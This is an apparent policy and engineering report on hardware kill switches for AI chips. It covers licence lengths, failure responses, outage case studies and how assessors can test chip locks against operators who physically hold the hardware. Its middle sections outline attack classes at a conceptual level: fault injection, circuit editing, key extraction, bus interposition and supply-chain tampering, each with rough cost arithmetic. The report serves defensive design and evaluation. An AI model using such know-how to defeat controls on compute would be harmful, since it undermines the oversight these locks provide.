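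Using two sensors can reduce false alarms or missed intrusions, but not both. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of intrusions, and they fail independently. If either sensor can trigger the response, only 0.01% of intrusions go undetected, but there are twice as many false alarms. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but missed intrusions rise to about 2%, and an attacker would then need to fool only one sensor.

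A compromise would be to halt the chip if one of the two sensors detects an intrusion and destroy it only if both do. An honest operator could then ask for an inspection and restart. This should work well against covert cheating, but a state that had openly seized the chips would have an intact device and plenty of time to study it. Against that opponent, the authoriser has to accept either more false alarms or weaker protection.

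Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so a bad software update might stop the chips but should not be able to destroy them.

### What the certified devices prove

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys, and level 4 is its highest rating. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with that rating in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. These are the best precedent for a tamper-responsive enclosure because customers can buy them and nobody has publicly broken one, although somebody did extract a key from an older IBM device.

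The record is less reassuring against a state, because the two companies publish little about how their protections work and a government that had defeated one would be unlikely to announce it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device, which is what a buyer most needs to know for a lock on chips.

The certificate also doesn't extend to AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers haven't extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips. They propose a similar standard with extra requirements for these chips, including tests for secrets that leak through power use or timing. Until such a standard exists, a seller might offer a certified guarantee processor inside an uncertified enclosure, so the buyer should check which part the certificate covers.

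### How soon either design could work

Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, counting the redesign and the wait for older chips to lose their value at the frontier. If a manufacturer began in October 2026, both stages would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. The 2024 CNAS report, which Ansari cites, gave a similar estimate, with 18 months to four years for development and then four years for the chips to become widespread enough.

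Petrie's paper on security blocks gives no timetable, but the blocks also have to go into new chips, so the same estimate is a reasonable guide.

Parts added to existing machines could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne expect these parts to take two to four years if they are easy to integrate, and think an outside project could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. They wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Even on their fastest schedule, work would have had to start almost immediately to meet that goal.

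Public evidence of progress is thin. The hope in the 2024 memo was to demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure power use in detail, which tests part of the monitoring but not the halt or the enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari put the enclosed guarantee processor in the same category as security blocks, which had no working prototype. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), from the same month, reports that full governance through the chip itself isn't yet available on most hardware. A company or government could have an unpublished prototype, but a buyer can't rely on that.

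| | Security blocks | FlexHEG in new chips | FlexHEG added to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Probably 3.7–7.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Help from the chip maker | Essential | Essential | Useful, but other companies could make some parts |
| Main weakness | A flaw shared by all blocks | A flaw in the processor or enclosure | An attacker may separate the processor from the chip |
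| Ease of audit | Simple block, difficult whole chip | Easier if the processor is a separate, open design | Easiest to inspect as a separate part |
| Protection for weights | None | Possible | Possible |

### Whether a rival can inspect it

A state that buys locked chips from a rival will want to know that the lock has no backdoor. The security blocks themselves should be easy to audit, since each is small and most are alike. It is harder to confirm that they guard every path through a chip with 80 billion transistors when the manufacturer keeps most of the design secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

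A separate guarantee processor avoids much of this difficulty. Its manufacturer could publish the whole design without revealing how the AI chip works, and inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware. However, the guarantee processor runs software that can change, so inspectors would have to examine each update as well.

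The enclosure may be the hardest part of flexHEG to make open source. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open so that rival states can trust it, but makers of secure enclosures commonly rely on keeping their methods secret. The level 4 devices therefore offer no precedent for an enclosure that has a public design and can still withstand attack by a state. If publishing the design made the enclosure much easier to break, the parties would have to either accept a secret design that one of them can't inspect or risk either party breaking into the enclosure.

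Ansari favours an enclosed guarantee processor for international verification because a single boundary is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks. For a kill switch against smugglers, the case for security blocks is stronger because they need no battery, airtight wall or self-destruct mechanism, and an attacker has to defeat them again on every chip. Blocks are seriously vulnerable to shared flaws, but a manufacturer can address this before production with independent tests and several kinds of block.

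A high-security chip could use both a sealed enclosure and many security blocks. The enclosure would protect the model's keys, and the guarantee processor would check what the chip was doing. If somebody broke through the enclosure, the security blocks would still require licences. The authoriser could require proof that the enclosure was intact before renewing those licences. A thief who removed the guarantee processor could then use the chip only until its current licences ran out.

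## Setting how long a permission lasts and what a failed check does

The authoriser also has to decide how long each licence lasts. A shorter licence stops a refused operator sooner, but makes an honest operator more likely to be shut down when a network or server fails. The chip receives no new licence in either case, so it responds to a refusal and an outage in the same way. A licence long enough to keep an honest operator running through a five-day outage also lets a refused operator keep running for five days.

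### How long a refused operator can keep running

With seven-day licences and one spare stored, an operator who is refused a new licence can keep running the model for up to 14 days, or 10.5 days on average if the refusal comes at a random moment. The requirement worked out for published weights allowed only seven days.

Hourly licences with no spare have the opposite problem, because a server failure can stop chips whose operators have done nothing wrong. If each chip asks for its next licence only when the current one runs out, a two-hour failure of the authoriser's servers stops some chips almost immediately and every compliant chip by the end of the first hour. Each compliant chip loses an hour and a half of work on average.

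Renewing early eases the trade-off. Suppose a licence lasts six days, but the chip renews it every day, and each new licence replaces the old one. A chip that is refused renewal then stops within six days, and an authorised chip can keep running for at least the first five days of an outage.

If new licences added to the old allowance instead, early renewal would create a stockpile. Security blocks do add licences together, so the authoriser would have to issue small top-ups and make sure that idle chips didn't collect them. Early renewal also works better for chips that request permission with a nonce than for chips that burn a fuse for each licence.

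*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. It also assumes that each block receives about two licences a day, which fits that recommendation only if chips renew their licences well before expiry.

A licence that counts operations or clock cycles lasts longer on a slow or idle chip, so if the requirement sets a deadline in days, the chip also needs a clock that the operator can't stop.

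### False halts across a fleet

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips renews daily, and one renewal in a million fails. The fleet then averages 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 false halts a day, or one every ten days. The table shows how this rate changes with the length of the licence if each chip renews only when its licence runs out.

| Licence length | Longest run after refusal, no spare | Longest run after refusal, one spare | False halts across 100,000 chips |
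|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2.4 a day |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | One every 10 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | One every 70 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | One every 300 days |

The requirement for published weights allowed one false halt per chip every 500 years. Within that limit, about one in 180,000 renewals could fail if they were daily, or one in 4.4 million if they were hourly.

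Early renewal also helps because it gives the chip time to retry a failed attempt. If each attempt fails one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail once in a billion renewals.

Retries don't help if the authoriser's servers stay down until the licence expires. If one outage a year stopped all 100,000 chips, each chip would have one false halt a year, which is 500 times the limit. An authoriser should therefore spend more effort on preventing failures that affect many chips at once than on making individual renewals slightly more reliable.

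### One halted chip in a large job

How much work a false halt wastes depends on what the chip was doing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes very large training runs at Meta, where the chips normally work in lockstep. If one fails, they all stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model, which takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 chips. One failed licence could therefore waste nearly 17,000 chip-hours.

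Licence failures could still cause only a small share of interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues expect a run of this size to suffer an ordinary failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If one licence in a million fails, daily licences would add one interruption for every 800 ordinary ones. Hourly licences would add 2.4 a day, a 3% increase that exceeds the 1% ceiling suggested for a kill switch.

If recovery takes ten minutes out of every 18, the chips spend only 44% of their time training. To reduce this loss, Meta divided them into 10 to 20 groups, each working on different data. When a chip fails, only its group has to restart, and the others continue after a short pause. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise useful training time to 80%. The test was too expensive to repeat, so the exact figures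 are uncertain.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had 38,236 explicit failures in three months, yet one job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time training. A developer with good recovery software can probably tolerate an occasional false halt.

Recovery software relies on replacement chips being ready to work, so spare chips would need current licences too. Meta's method also reboots the GPUs in the affected group. If rebooting cut the GPUs' power, their security blocks would lose their allowances, and 5,000 to 10,000 chips might need new licences every 18 minutes. The specification should list which kinds of restart preserve the allowance.

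If 100,000 chips had daily licences that expired evenly throughout the day, more than one licence would expire every second. If those chips ran a job in lockstep and renewed only at the last moment, the job would stop almost as soon as the authoriser's server stopped. It would be better for chips in the same group to share an expiry time, and for different groups to have different times.

### What the chip does when a check fails

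A full stop is the safest response if the computation itself is dangerous, for example if a model is breaking into other people's computers. It is also the easiest to test. But a hospital that uses a model to read emergency scans would lose the service without warning.

The chip could instead finish its current work and refuse anything new. This would let the hospital complete a scan or a power company complete a demand forecast. A training run can last for months, though, so the rule would need to limit how long existing work may continue.

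Running at reduced speed after a failed check has a similar appeal. At 1% of normal speed, a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 15 years instead of 56 days. A medical model that normally answers in two seconds would take over three minutes, which might be acceptable for a routine scan. The same slowdown would make a grid controller useless, because it has to react within seconds. A large fleet could still run a few copies of a dangerous model.

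A failed check could instead disable only selected functions. For example, a chip might lose its fast links to other chips but continue to work alone. This would stop large training runs while letting small medical and forecasting models keep running, but any dangerous model small enough to fit on one chip would also keep running.

A grace period keeps everything running for a while after the licence expires. It counts towards the time to stop, so a six-day licence with one day of grace gives an operator whose renewal is refused seven days. Unlike a seven-day licence, this arrangement lets the chip warn its operator of a problem before any work stops. Limiting grace to failed connections would not deny it to a hostile operator, who could discard the refusal and pretend that it never arrived.

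Hospitals and power companies might ask for chips that fail open. Such chips would be well worth stealing, because they would run forever without a licence. Giving a small number of named chips longer licences would be a safer concession. An opponent that seized 100 chips with 30-day licences and no spare licences could use them for at most 30 days.

These operators also need a way to manage without the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to find alternative models. If the lock is on the chips, an alternative model isn't enough, and a hospital's backup would need separately licensed machines or staff who can do the work without AI.

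### Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already uses grace periods and reduced service to enforce paid licences for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a graphics chip. According to Nvidia's current documentation (*Licensing*), a virtual machine that starts without a licence works normally for 20 minutes, then its computing performance falls to "an idle level".

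A machine that had a licence but has lost contact with the licence server keeps its full capability for much longer, seven days by default, before slowing down. In both cases, full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a licence.

Version 16 of the software reduced service in stages, according to Nvidia's guide. After 20 minutes without a licence, it limited graphics to 15 frames a second and slowed programs that used CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its chips. After 24 hours, it cut graphics to three frames a second and stopped CUDA.

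Nvidia enforces these licences in software and its aim is to get paid, so they are better evidence of what honest customers need than of what would stop a hostile state. Seven days is a long time for a kill switch. A kill switch also shouldn't give every restart a fresh 20 minutes, because an operator could keep working by restarting repeatedly. The chip would have to record how much of the grace period it had used.

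Honest customers sometimes fail to get a licence. Nvidia's list of known issues includes failures after a driver upgrade, failures when the network uses a proxy server, and replies that arrive too late.

Nvidia (2025) describes another problem, caused by licences that last too long. If a virtual machine shuts down abruptly, the server continues to count its licence as in use for seven days. A site that creates and discards many machines can therefore run out of licences. Nvidia recommends a shorter licence period for such sites.

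### Certificates that expired by accident

A security certificate is a signed file used to verify software or a computer, usually until a fixed date. Software that won't run with an expired certificate behaves much like a dead-man's switch. In 2018, two companies accidentally stopped their customers' equipment by letting certificates expire.

On 7 March, every Oculus Rift virtual reality headset stopped working. Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018) explains that Oculus had let the certificate for one of its software files expire. Oculus couldn't send out a fix in the usual way because the expired certificate also blocked updates.

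Oculus's Rift headsets were unusable for "the better part of a day", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). Oculus had them working again at about midnight, and PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users* (2018) reported that the company gave affected customers $15 in store credit.

A much larger failure followed on 6 December, when a certificate expired at 4.30 a.m. in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the regulator Ofcom, says the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) says it also disrupted some NHS trusts and London's transport timetable service.

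O2's incident team was working within 20 minutes but took around 12 hours to find a fix that worked. O2 then restored services in stages to avoid overloading the network.

The same fault affected SoftBank in Japan. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), all its Ericsson packet switches in Tokyo and Osaka failed, as did the same equipment at operators in 11 countries. Having two sites didn't protect SoftBank, because both ran software with the same expiry date. The Japan Times (2018) reported that people couldn't call for a fire engine or an ambulance.

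On the day of the outage, Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) named an expired certificate as the main issue in its initial analysis. Ofcom later investigated and confirmed that the expiry had triggered the failure.

SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version of the software. On a licensed chip, rollback protection might prevent that repair. The manufacturer should keep a second tested version of the firmware that the chip's version counter still allows.

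Ofcom concluded that O2 had met its legal obligations. It considered O2's testing procedures robust, but Ericsson had written the certificate into the software without telling O2 of the risk. Anyone buying a kill switch should ask for a list of every expiry date in the system and test what happens when each one passes. The list should also cover the authoriser's own equipment, because Nvidia's licence servers, for example, can depend on a file that expires after three years.

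### Restarting after an outage

Bringing the authoriser's server back may not be enough to restart the fleet, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, learned in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a management system keeps a short lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes. Without a current lease, a server can't start new virtual machines, but existing ones keep running.

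On the night of 19 October, the management system lost access to a database for just over two and a half hours, and leases began to expire. When the database returned, so many servers needed new leases that the system's attempts to issue them timed out before they could finish. The system then queued retries, which added to the backlog.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management system, and every server had a lease again about three hours after the database came back. Full recovery took another eight hours because of backlogs elsewhere.

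An AI authoriser could have the same problem. With 100,000 chips on hourly licences, it normally has to renew about 28 a second. If it can manage only 28, relicensing the whole fleet after an outage takes an hour, by which time the first chips need renewing again. With ten times that capacity, it would take six minutes. Staggering expiry times across groups of chips spreads the normal load, but doesn't help after an outage long enough to stop them all. The authoriser should therefore relicense chips in batches after an outage, starting with essential services, and practise this on a large simulated fleet.

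Those tests should include wrong responses as well as missing ones. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system failed to respond. On the night of the outage, the system responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Backup channels and rehearsals

A backup channel helps only if it can deliver a new licence before the current one expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using satellite links or physically carrying storage devices to the site. A courier who takes two days could keep a site running if its licence had five days left, but not if it had an hour left. Nvidia lets a machine without a network connection use a licence from a local file, and a second local licence server can take over if the first one fails.

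A backup authoriser must have the same up-to-date list of refused operators as the main one. Otherwise, a refused operator could get a licence from the backup. Another channel does not help if the authoriser has lost its signing keys.

Rehearsals can show whether the switch stops chips on time and whether operators can cope without them. The authoriser could withhold licences from 1% of a fleet on an agreed date, measure how long those chips keep running, then renew the licences. A hospital could use the same exercise to test its backup arrangements while most of its machines still work.

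Few organisations seem to test their shutdowns, even for simpler cases. ITPro reports a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks isn't a neutral source, and stopping an agent is different from stopping a chip, but the result suggests buyers shouldn't assume anyone has tested the switch.

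The worked requirement for the leased model leaves very little time for any backup to work. The switch must stop the model within an hour, but may interrupt the customer's service for no more than one hour a year. With 55-minute licences that renew every five minutes, the model could keep running through a 50-minute outage. A two-hour outage would stop it for at least 65 minutes, breaking the annual limit even with an instant restart, and the AWS database was unavailable for more than two hours. The developer would need either a second authoriser that doesn't share the first one's servers, network or expiry dates, or a customer willing to accept more lost hours.

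## Testing the switch against an operator who holds the hardware

An operator who holds the hardware can open the case, study a chip for months and ruin as many chips as they can afford. So besides confirming that an expired licence stops the model, the assessor needs to estimate what it would cost this operator to get round the switch, both on one chip and on 10,000.

### Six kinds of attack

The ratings in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements on a finished switch. They draw mainly on the threat analyses in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and those by Petrie and Aarne.

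| Kind of attack | Skill and equipment | Whether it scales | How it may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work routed around the check | Good programmers, ordinary computers | Very well, since others can copy the software | More power use than the licences explain |
| Induced faults | Hardware specialists, laboratory equipment | Poorly if most attempts fail | Unexplained crashes and restarts, ruined chips |
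| Circuit editing | Rare specialists, a chip-analysis laboratory | Poorly, because each chip needs its own edits | Opened packages, missing chips |
| Extraction of secrets | Anything from a modest laboratory to an advanced one | Very well if many chips share the secret | Often no physical sign |
| Interception of data between chips | Electronics specialists, sometimes rare equipment | One machine may be enough to steal weights | Added parts, opened enclosures |
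| Changes in the supply chain | Insiders or a state | Very well, across a whole production run | Differences between sampled chips and the approved design |

### Getting round the check or disturbing it

An operator might leave the check intact and find work that the chip can do without passing it. On a chip with security blocks, this would be a program that uses only circuits that no block controls. For a switch that disables the links between chips, Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly add devices to join clusters that are supposed to be separate.

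This attack deserves testing early because it needs no laboratory, and one successful program could work on every chip of the same type. Testers can audit the chip's layout for unguarded paths. They can also let the licences expire, run many kinds of program and check whether any completes useful work.

An independent power meter provides a further check, since its readings are hard to falsify without physical changes. If a chip draws full power for a day while its licence meter records one hour of use, either the licence meter is faulty or somebody has bypassed it.

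An attacker can induce a fault by briefly disturbing the chip, which can make it get a simple check wrong, such as whether a signature is valid. The attacker then doesn't need to forge a licence. Such faults are usually unreliable, and designers can make them even less reliable by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

Suppose a chip runs three independent checks, all of which must pass, and an attempt has a 1% chance of fooling each one. An attempt then has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but the operator can keep trying. At one attempt every ten seconds, a million attempts take 116 days. An operator might accept that delay to steal one valuable model, but not to unlock each of 10,000 chips.

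The assessor should ask what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests detectors that wipe a block's remaining allowance when they sense a disturbance. An overly sensitive detector would also wipe the allowances of honest operators with an unsteady power supply, so it also needs testing under ordinary data centre conditions. The assessor should also check whether one successful attack unlocks the chip permanently or only until the next restart.

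### Editing circuits and extracting secrets

Circuit editing changes the chip itself, for example so that a check always passes. The finest features on AI chips are too small for most common editing equipment. Designers can make editing harder by placing the licence circuits beside the operation they control, so that a mistake ruins the chip. They can also keep several copies of the usage counter in each block, or put blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as inside the stacked memory.

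These obstacles may weaken with time. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and editing equipment are getting cheaper. Chip makers also use similar methods to investigate faulty products, so the expertise isn't confined to attackers. Assessors should therefore date their estimates of the cost per chip and revise them every year or two.

Extracting a secret can do more damage than editing a circuit, because the attacker ends up with a file that anyone can copy. The secret might be the key that decrypts a model, or the private key a chip uses to prove its identity. Attackers can extract it by imaging the chip or by inferring it from the chip's power use or emissions as the chip runs.

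The main type of security block has no secret to steal. In other designs, each chip should have its own secret key, and the chip's timing and power use should not vary with that key.

Someone may steal a chip's identity without leaving a mark on the chip, but the authoriser can still detect the copy from its records. Under Petrie's firmware design, a chip that runs continuously needs about 47 licences a year. If the authoriser receives 94 requests from one identity in a year, two chips are probably using it. A developer would have no such record if somebody used a stolen key to decrypt a model offline.

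### Intercepting data between chips

An operator can reach the connections that carry data between chips without opening the chips. Reading this traffic may be enough to defeat a lock on the weights, because the traffic can include the weights. Reading is less of a threat to a lock on the chips, since licences aren't secret, but an operator could alter the data to give a guarantee processor false measurements.

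Encryption stops the operator from reading the data, and an authentication code attached to each packet reveals any changes. Checking every packet takes a lot of computing power, so Petrie and Aarne propose checking a secret, random selection. If the devices check 1% of packets, an operator who alters 300 has a 95% chance of getting caught. This method uses less computing power but leaves the data readable, so it can't keep the model's weights secret.

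An operator might also take a machine apart and reassemble it with different components. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each one works only with the parts it was paired with. Data centres regularly replace failed parts, so the manufacturer would need a secure way to approve replacements.

### Changes before the chips arrive

An insider at the designer or factory could weaken the lock on an entire production run. The usual countermeasure is to take apart and image a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips have been altered, inspectors need to sample 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Imaging destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost about $9 million.

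Sampling protects weights much less. If only one chip in 10,000 has a backdoor, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it, and that one chip may be all the attacker needs. Inspectors must also recognise the alteration when they see it. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden changes harder to find, though it also makes attacks harder to carry out.

Comparing chips with the approved design won't reveal a weakness in the design itself. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state helping to design an enclosure could steer the project towards one with a flaw it knows how to exploit. Reviewers who are independent of all the designers should therefore examine the plans before production starts.

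If the guarantee processor is added to existing machines, somebody could also divert chips before it goes in. Building the processor into the main chip makes this much harder.

### What the makers of TEEs exclude

Makers of TEEs don't promise to stop all of these attacks. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and Nvidia's white paper that August still excluded such attacks.

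In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks. They say equipment inserted into the connections to the GPU or the server's memory should not be able to leak data. Nvidia encrypts data entering or leaving the GPU, but protection for data in the server's main memory depends on the maker of the main processor, AMD or Intel.

Academic researchers have since used physical access to break the memory protection on recent AMD and Intel server processors. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. A buyer therefore can't rely on Nvidia's promise about server memory if the operator might attack it physically.

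Intel acknowledges in its background note on memory encryption that this kind of attack can also target attestation keys. An attacker with a genuine key could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and a developer who trusted the attestation would send the weights to that machine. This is a serious problem for designs like AIGovTool, in which the custodian relies on Intel's attestation when releasing the model.

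Buyers also need to ask which kind of memory protection a processor has. Intel (2026) explains that some, but not all, of its processors can attach an integrity code to each piece of encrypted data to reveal changes. The code takes up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, so it makes the server less reliable. Intel's list of what goes into the code includes no counter or date, so the code may not detect when someone replaces the data with an old copy. The licence counter should therefore stay inside the processor.

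Servers with eight Hopper GPUs send data over the links between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise the Hopper traffic. It adds that suitable equipment may be hard to obtain because the link is proprietary. That difficulty might stop a thief, but it would be a minor obstacle for a state.

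Nvidia also offers confidential computing on its newer Rubin chips, according to *Confidential AI Solutions*, but the August 2025 white paper covers only Hopper and Blackwell, so it doesn't show which physical attacks Nvidia excludes for Rubin.

TEEs could still be useful for a kill switch. Petrie and Aarne think that software protected by a TEE may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. But they think it is probably insecure against sophisticated opponents with unrestricted physical access.

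### What it costs to unlock 10,000 chips

Petrie and Aarne propose that getting round a lock should cost most opponents more than it is worth in most circumstances, so the lock doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. An assessor can use simple arithmetic to test whether a lock on chips meets this standard. All the figures below are assumptions.

Suppose 10,000 chips are worth $300 million if they work without a licence, and an attack costs $5 million to develop plus $2,000 per chip. Unlocking them all costs $5 million + (10,000 × $2,000) = $25 million, so the attacker gains $275 million and the lock clearly doesn't deter the attack.

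If unlocking each chip costs $25,000, the total cost rises to $255 million. The attacker still gains $45 million in theory, but a few setbacks could eliminate that gain, so the lock is nearly enough to deter the attack. The attacker would break even at $29,500 a chip.

The attacker also has to unlock enough chips to recover the development cost, which takes 1,000 chips at $25,000 a chip and 179 at $2,000 a chip.

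These totals assume that the attacker already has the chips and that every attempt works. A smuggler has to buy the chips first, and each failure may ruin one. The full cost is then:

total cost = D + N(b + c) ÷ s

Failed attempts raise the cost of an attack because the attacker must replace each ruined chip. Suppose the attack costs $5 million to develop, locked chips sell for $10,000 on the black market and each attempt costs $2,000. If every attempt works, 10,000 unlocked chips cost $125 million. If half the attempts fail, they cost $245 million, and if fewer than about 41% succeed, they cost more than $300 million. Testers should therefore report how often an attack ruins the chip, even if the attack eventually works.

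Delay also reduces the attacker's profit. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a useful life of about three years. If their value falls evenly over that time, the $300 million fleet is worth $200 million after one year. An attack that costs $255 million and takes a year to develop would therefore lose money.

If the opponent wants to avoid detection, the assessor should add the expected penalty to the cost of the attack. A 50% chance of losing $600 million adds $300 million, so even the $25 million attack is no longer worthwhile.

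Market prices are a poor guide to what a state would pay for advanced chips. A government that can't buy them anywhere might value 10,000 of them at several billion dollars. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder without perfect verification. That precedent isn't reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

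### When one success is enough

The result is very different for a lock on the weights, because the attacker pays the cost per chip only once. Suppose a stolen model is worth $300 million and the attack again costs $5 million to develop. If attacking the chip costs $2,000, the total is $5,002,000. If it costs $25,000, the total is $5,025,000. Making each chip 12.5 times as expensive to attack therefore raises the total by less than 0.5%.

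A high failure rate doesn't help the defender much either if the attacker has plenty of chips. If 99% of attempts fail, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average. At $25,000 an attempt, plus $30,000 for each ruined chip, the attempts cost $5.5 million. Including development, the attacker spends $10.5 million to steal a model worth $300 million.

Expense alone would deter this attacker only if the first successful attack cost about $300 million to develop. A developer can also reduce the risk by limiting how many chips can decrypt the model. With eight such chips, an attack that works 1% of the time and otherwise ruins the chip has a 7.7% chance of ever succeeding, compared with the 99.3% calculated earlier for 500 chips.

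### How the designs compare

The scores in this table are judgements that assume each design is implemented competently. "Good" means the design should stop most attempts, "partial" means it should delay or deter some, and "poor" means the opponent would probably get round it. The inspected company wants to avoid getting caught, while the covert project works at a secret site with a budget of around $1 billion.

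| Design | Status | Inspected company | Thieves and smugglers | Covert project | State acting openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check in ordinary software | Easy to build | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Disguised weights with a TEE | Tested in research, without expiring permission | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Whole model in a TEE, with expiring permission | Small demonstrations | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
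| Firmware licence | Described only | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Security blocks | Described only | Good | Good | Good if the blocks share no flaw | Partial |
| FlexHEG in a tamper-evident enclosure | Power-measurement prototype only | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| FlexHEG in a tamper-responsive enclosure | Described only | Good | Good | Partial | Partial for chips, poor for weights |

Nobody is known to have built the highest-scoring designs, so their scores are also the least certain. Firmware licences score only "partial" against smugglers because chips that never receive the update keep running. The tamper-evident enclosure scores poorly outside inspected sites because nobody would check the seals.

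No design scores "good" against a state acting openly. A lock on chips with a partial score could still be enough if it only has to delay the state for a year. A lock on weights has to withstand every attempt, so a partial score may be of little use.

### What an independent test should include

The published accounts of firmware licensing, security blocks and flexHEG report no test of a complete AI kill switch. Petrie and Aarne defer red-teaming, in which outsiders try to break a system. Engineers ran AIGovTool and VECODI, but neither demonstration showed that the switch could withstand physical attacks.

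Some testing could start before anyone builds a complete switch. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest existing TEEs, counters and meters for this purpose, because their makers designed them to resist other threats. Researchers could also try some protections on reprogrammable chips without a chip maker's help. Those results would help improve the design but wouldn't show how well a finished AI chip resists attack.

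Outside testers need the design documents and source code as well as the product. Google reviewed version 1.5 of TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, but the source code of one component was not available. The review also left out attacks that reveal how protected software uses memory. A buyer who saw only "independently reviewed" could miss such gaps, so the published report should list everything the testers did not examine.

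Without the maker's cooperation, testers can spend much of their time working out how the system fits together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it worked, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia. A contract for testing a kill switch should likewise let testers report flaws privately to the maker, then publish them once the maker has had time to fix them.

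Testers should pick their chips at random from ordinary production, since a manufacturer could otherwise supply unusually good ones. The number they need depends on what the lock protects. If an attack is tried once on each of 100 chips and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for a lock on chips, because at that rate an attacker with 10,000 chips would unlock about 300, well below the limit of 1,000 in the worked requirement.

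An attack that succeeded 3% of the time would be disastrous for a lock on weights. Showing that the success rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, and the chips alone would cost $90 million. Even 3,000 failures would cover only the methods the testers had tried. If a weight lock passes its tests, a developer should therefore treat the result as evidence that the known attacks are difficult, not as proof that the model is safe.

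The tests should cover repairs too. An operator who opens an enclosure to replace a part has an excuse for broken seals and missing chips. Petrie and Aarne recommend testing enclosures and maintenance rules together, under conditions close to those in a working data centre. A tester could pose as a repair technician and try to tamper with a machine during an approved visit.

Testers should repeat the tests for every firmware release, because a new version can remove a protection that worked in the last one. Most of these tests can run automatically. They should cover expired licences, old licences, licences for other chips, older firmware and repeated restarts, and confirm that the maker's debugging access is closed in every operating mode. Testers should use the exact signed file that customers will receive, because it can differ from the internal version. Nvidia, for example, accidentally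 released an unrestricted driver for the RTX 3060.

Physical tests are too expensive to repeat for every release. The testers should repeat them when the hardware changes, when new firmware changes how the chip performs its checks, or when researchers publish a better attack. They should report the cost of the first successful attack separately from the cost of each later one, so a buyer can redo the calculation for its own model or fleet.

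## Choosing who holds the keys

An authoriser that makes a mistake or abuses its power may stop the wrong machines, even if no operator can defeat the switch. The authoriser decides which machines may run, signs their licences and delivers them, but different organisations can do these three jobs. Whoever can withhold a signature holds the power to stop a machine. Delivery gives little power, because a signed licence is an ordinary file that anyone can pass on.

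### Five candidates

Castro opposes kill switches in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written in March 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In his example, Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to an Indian technology company, which later resells them to a Chinese firm. The authoriser then refuses new licences, and the chips become useless. The example is still a good test of who should hold the key, because somebody has to discover the resale and be willing to act on it.

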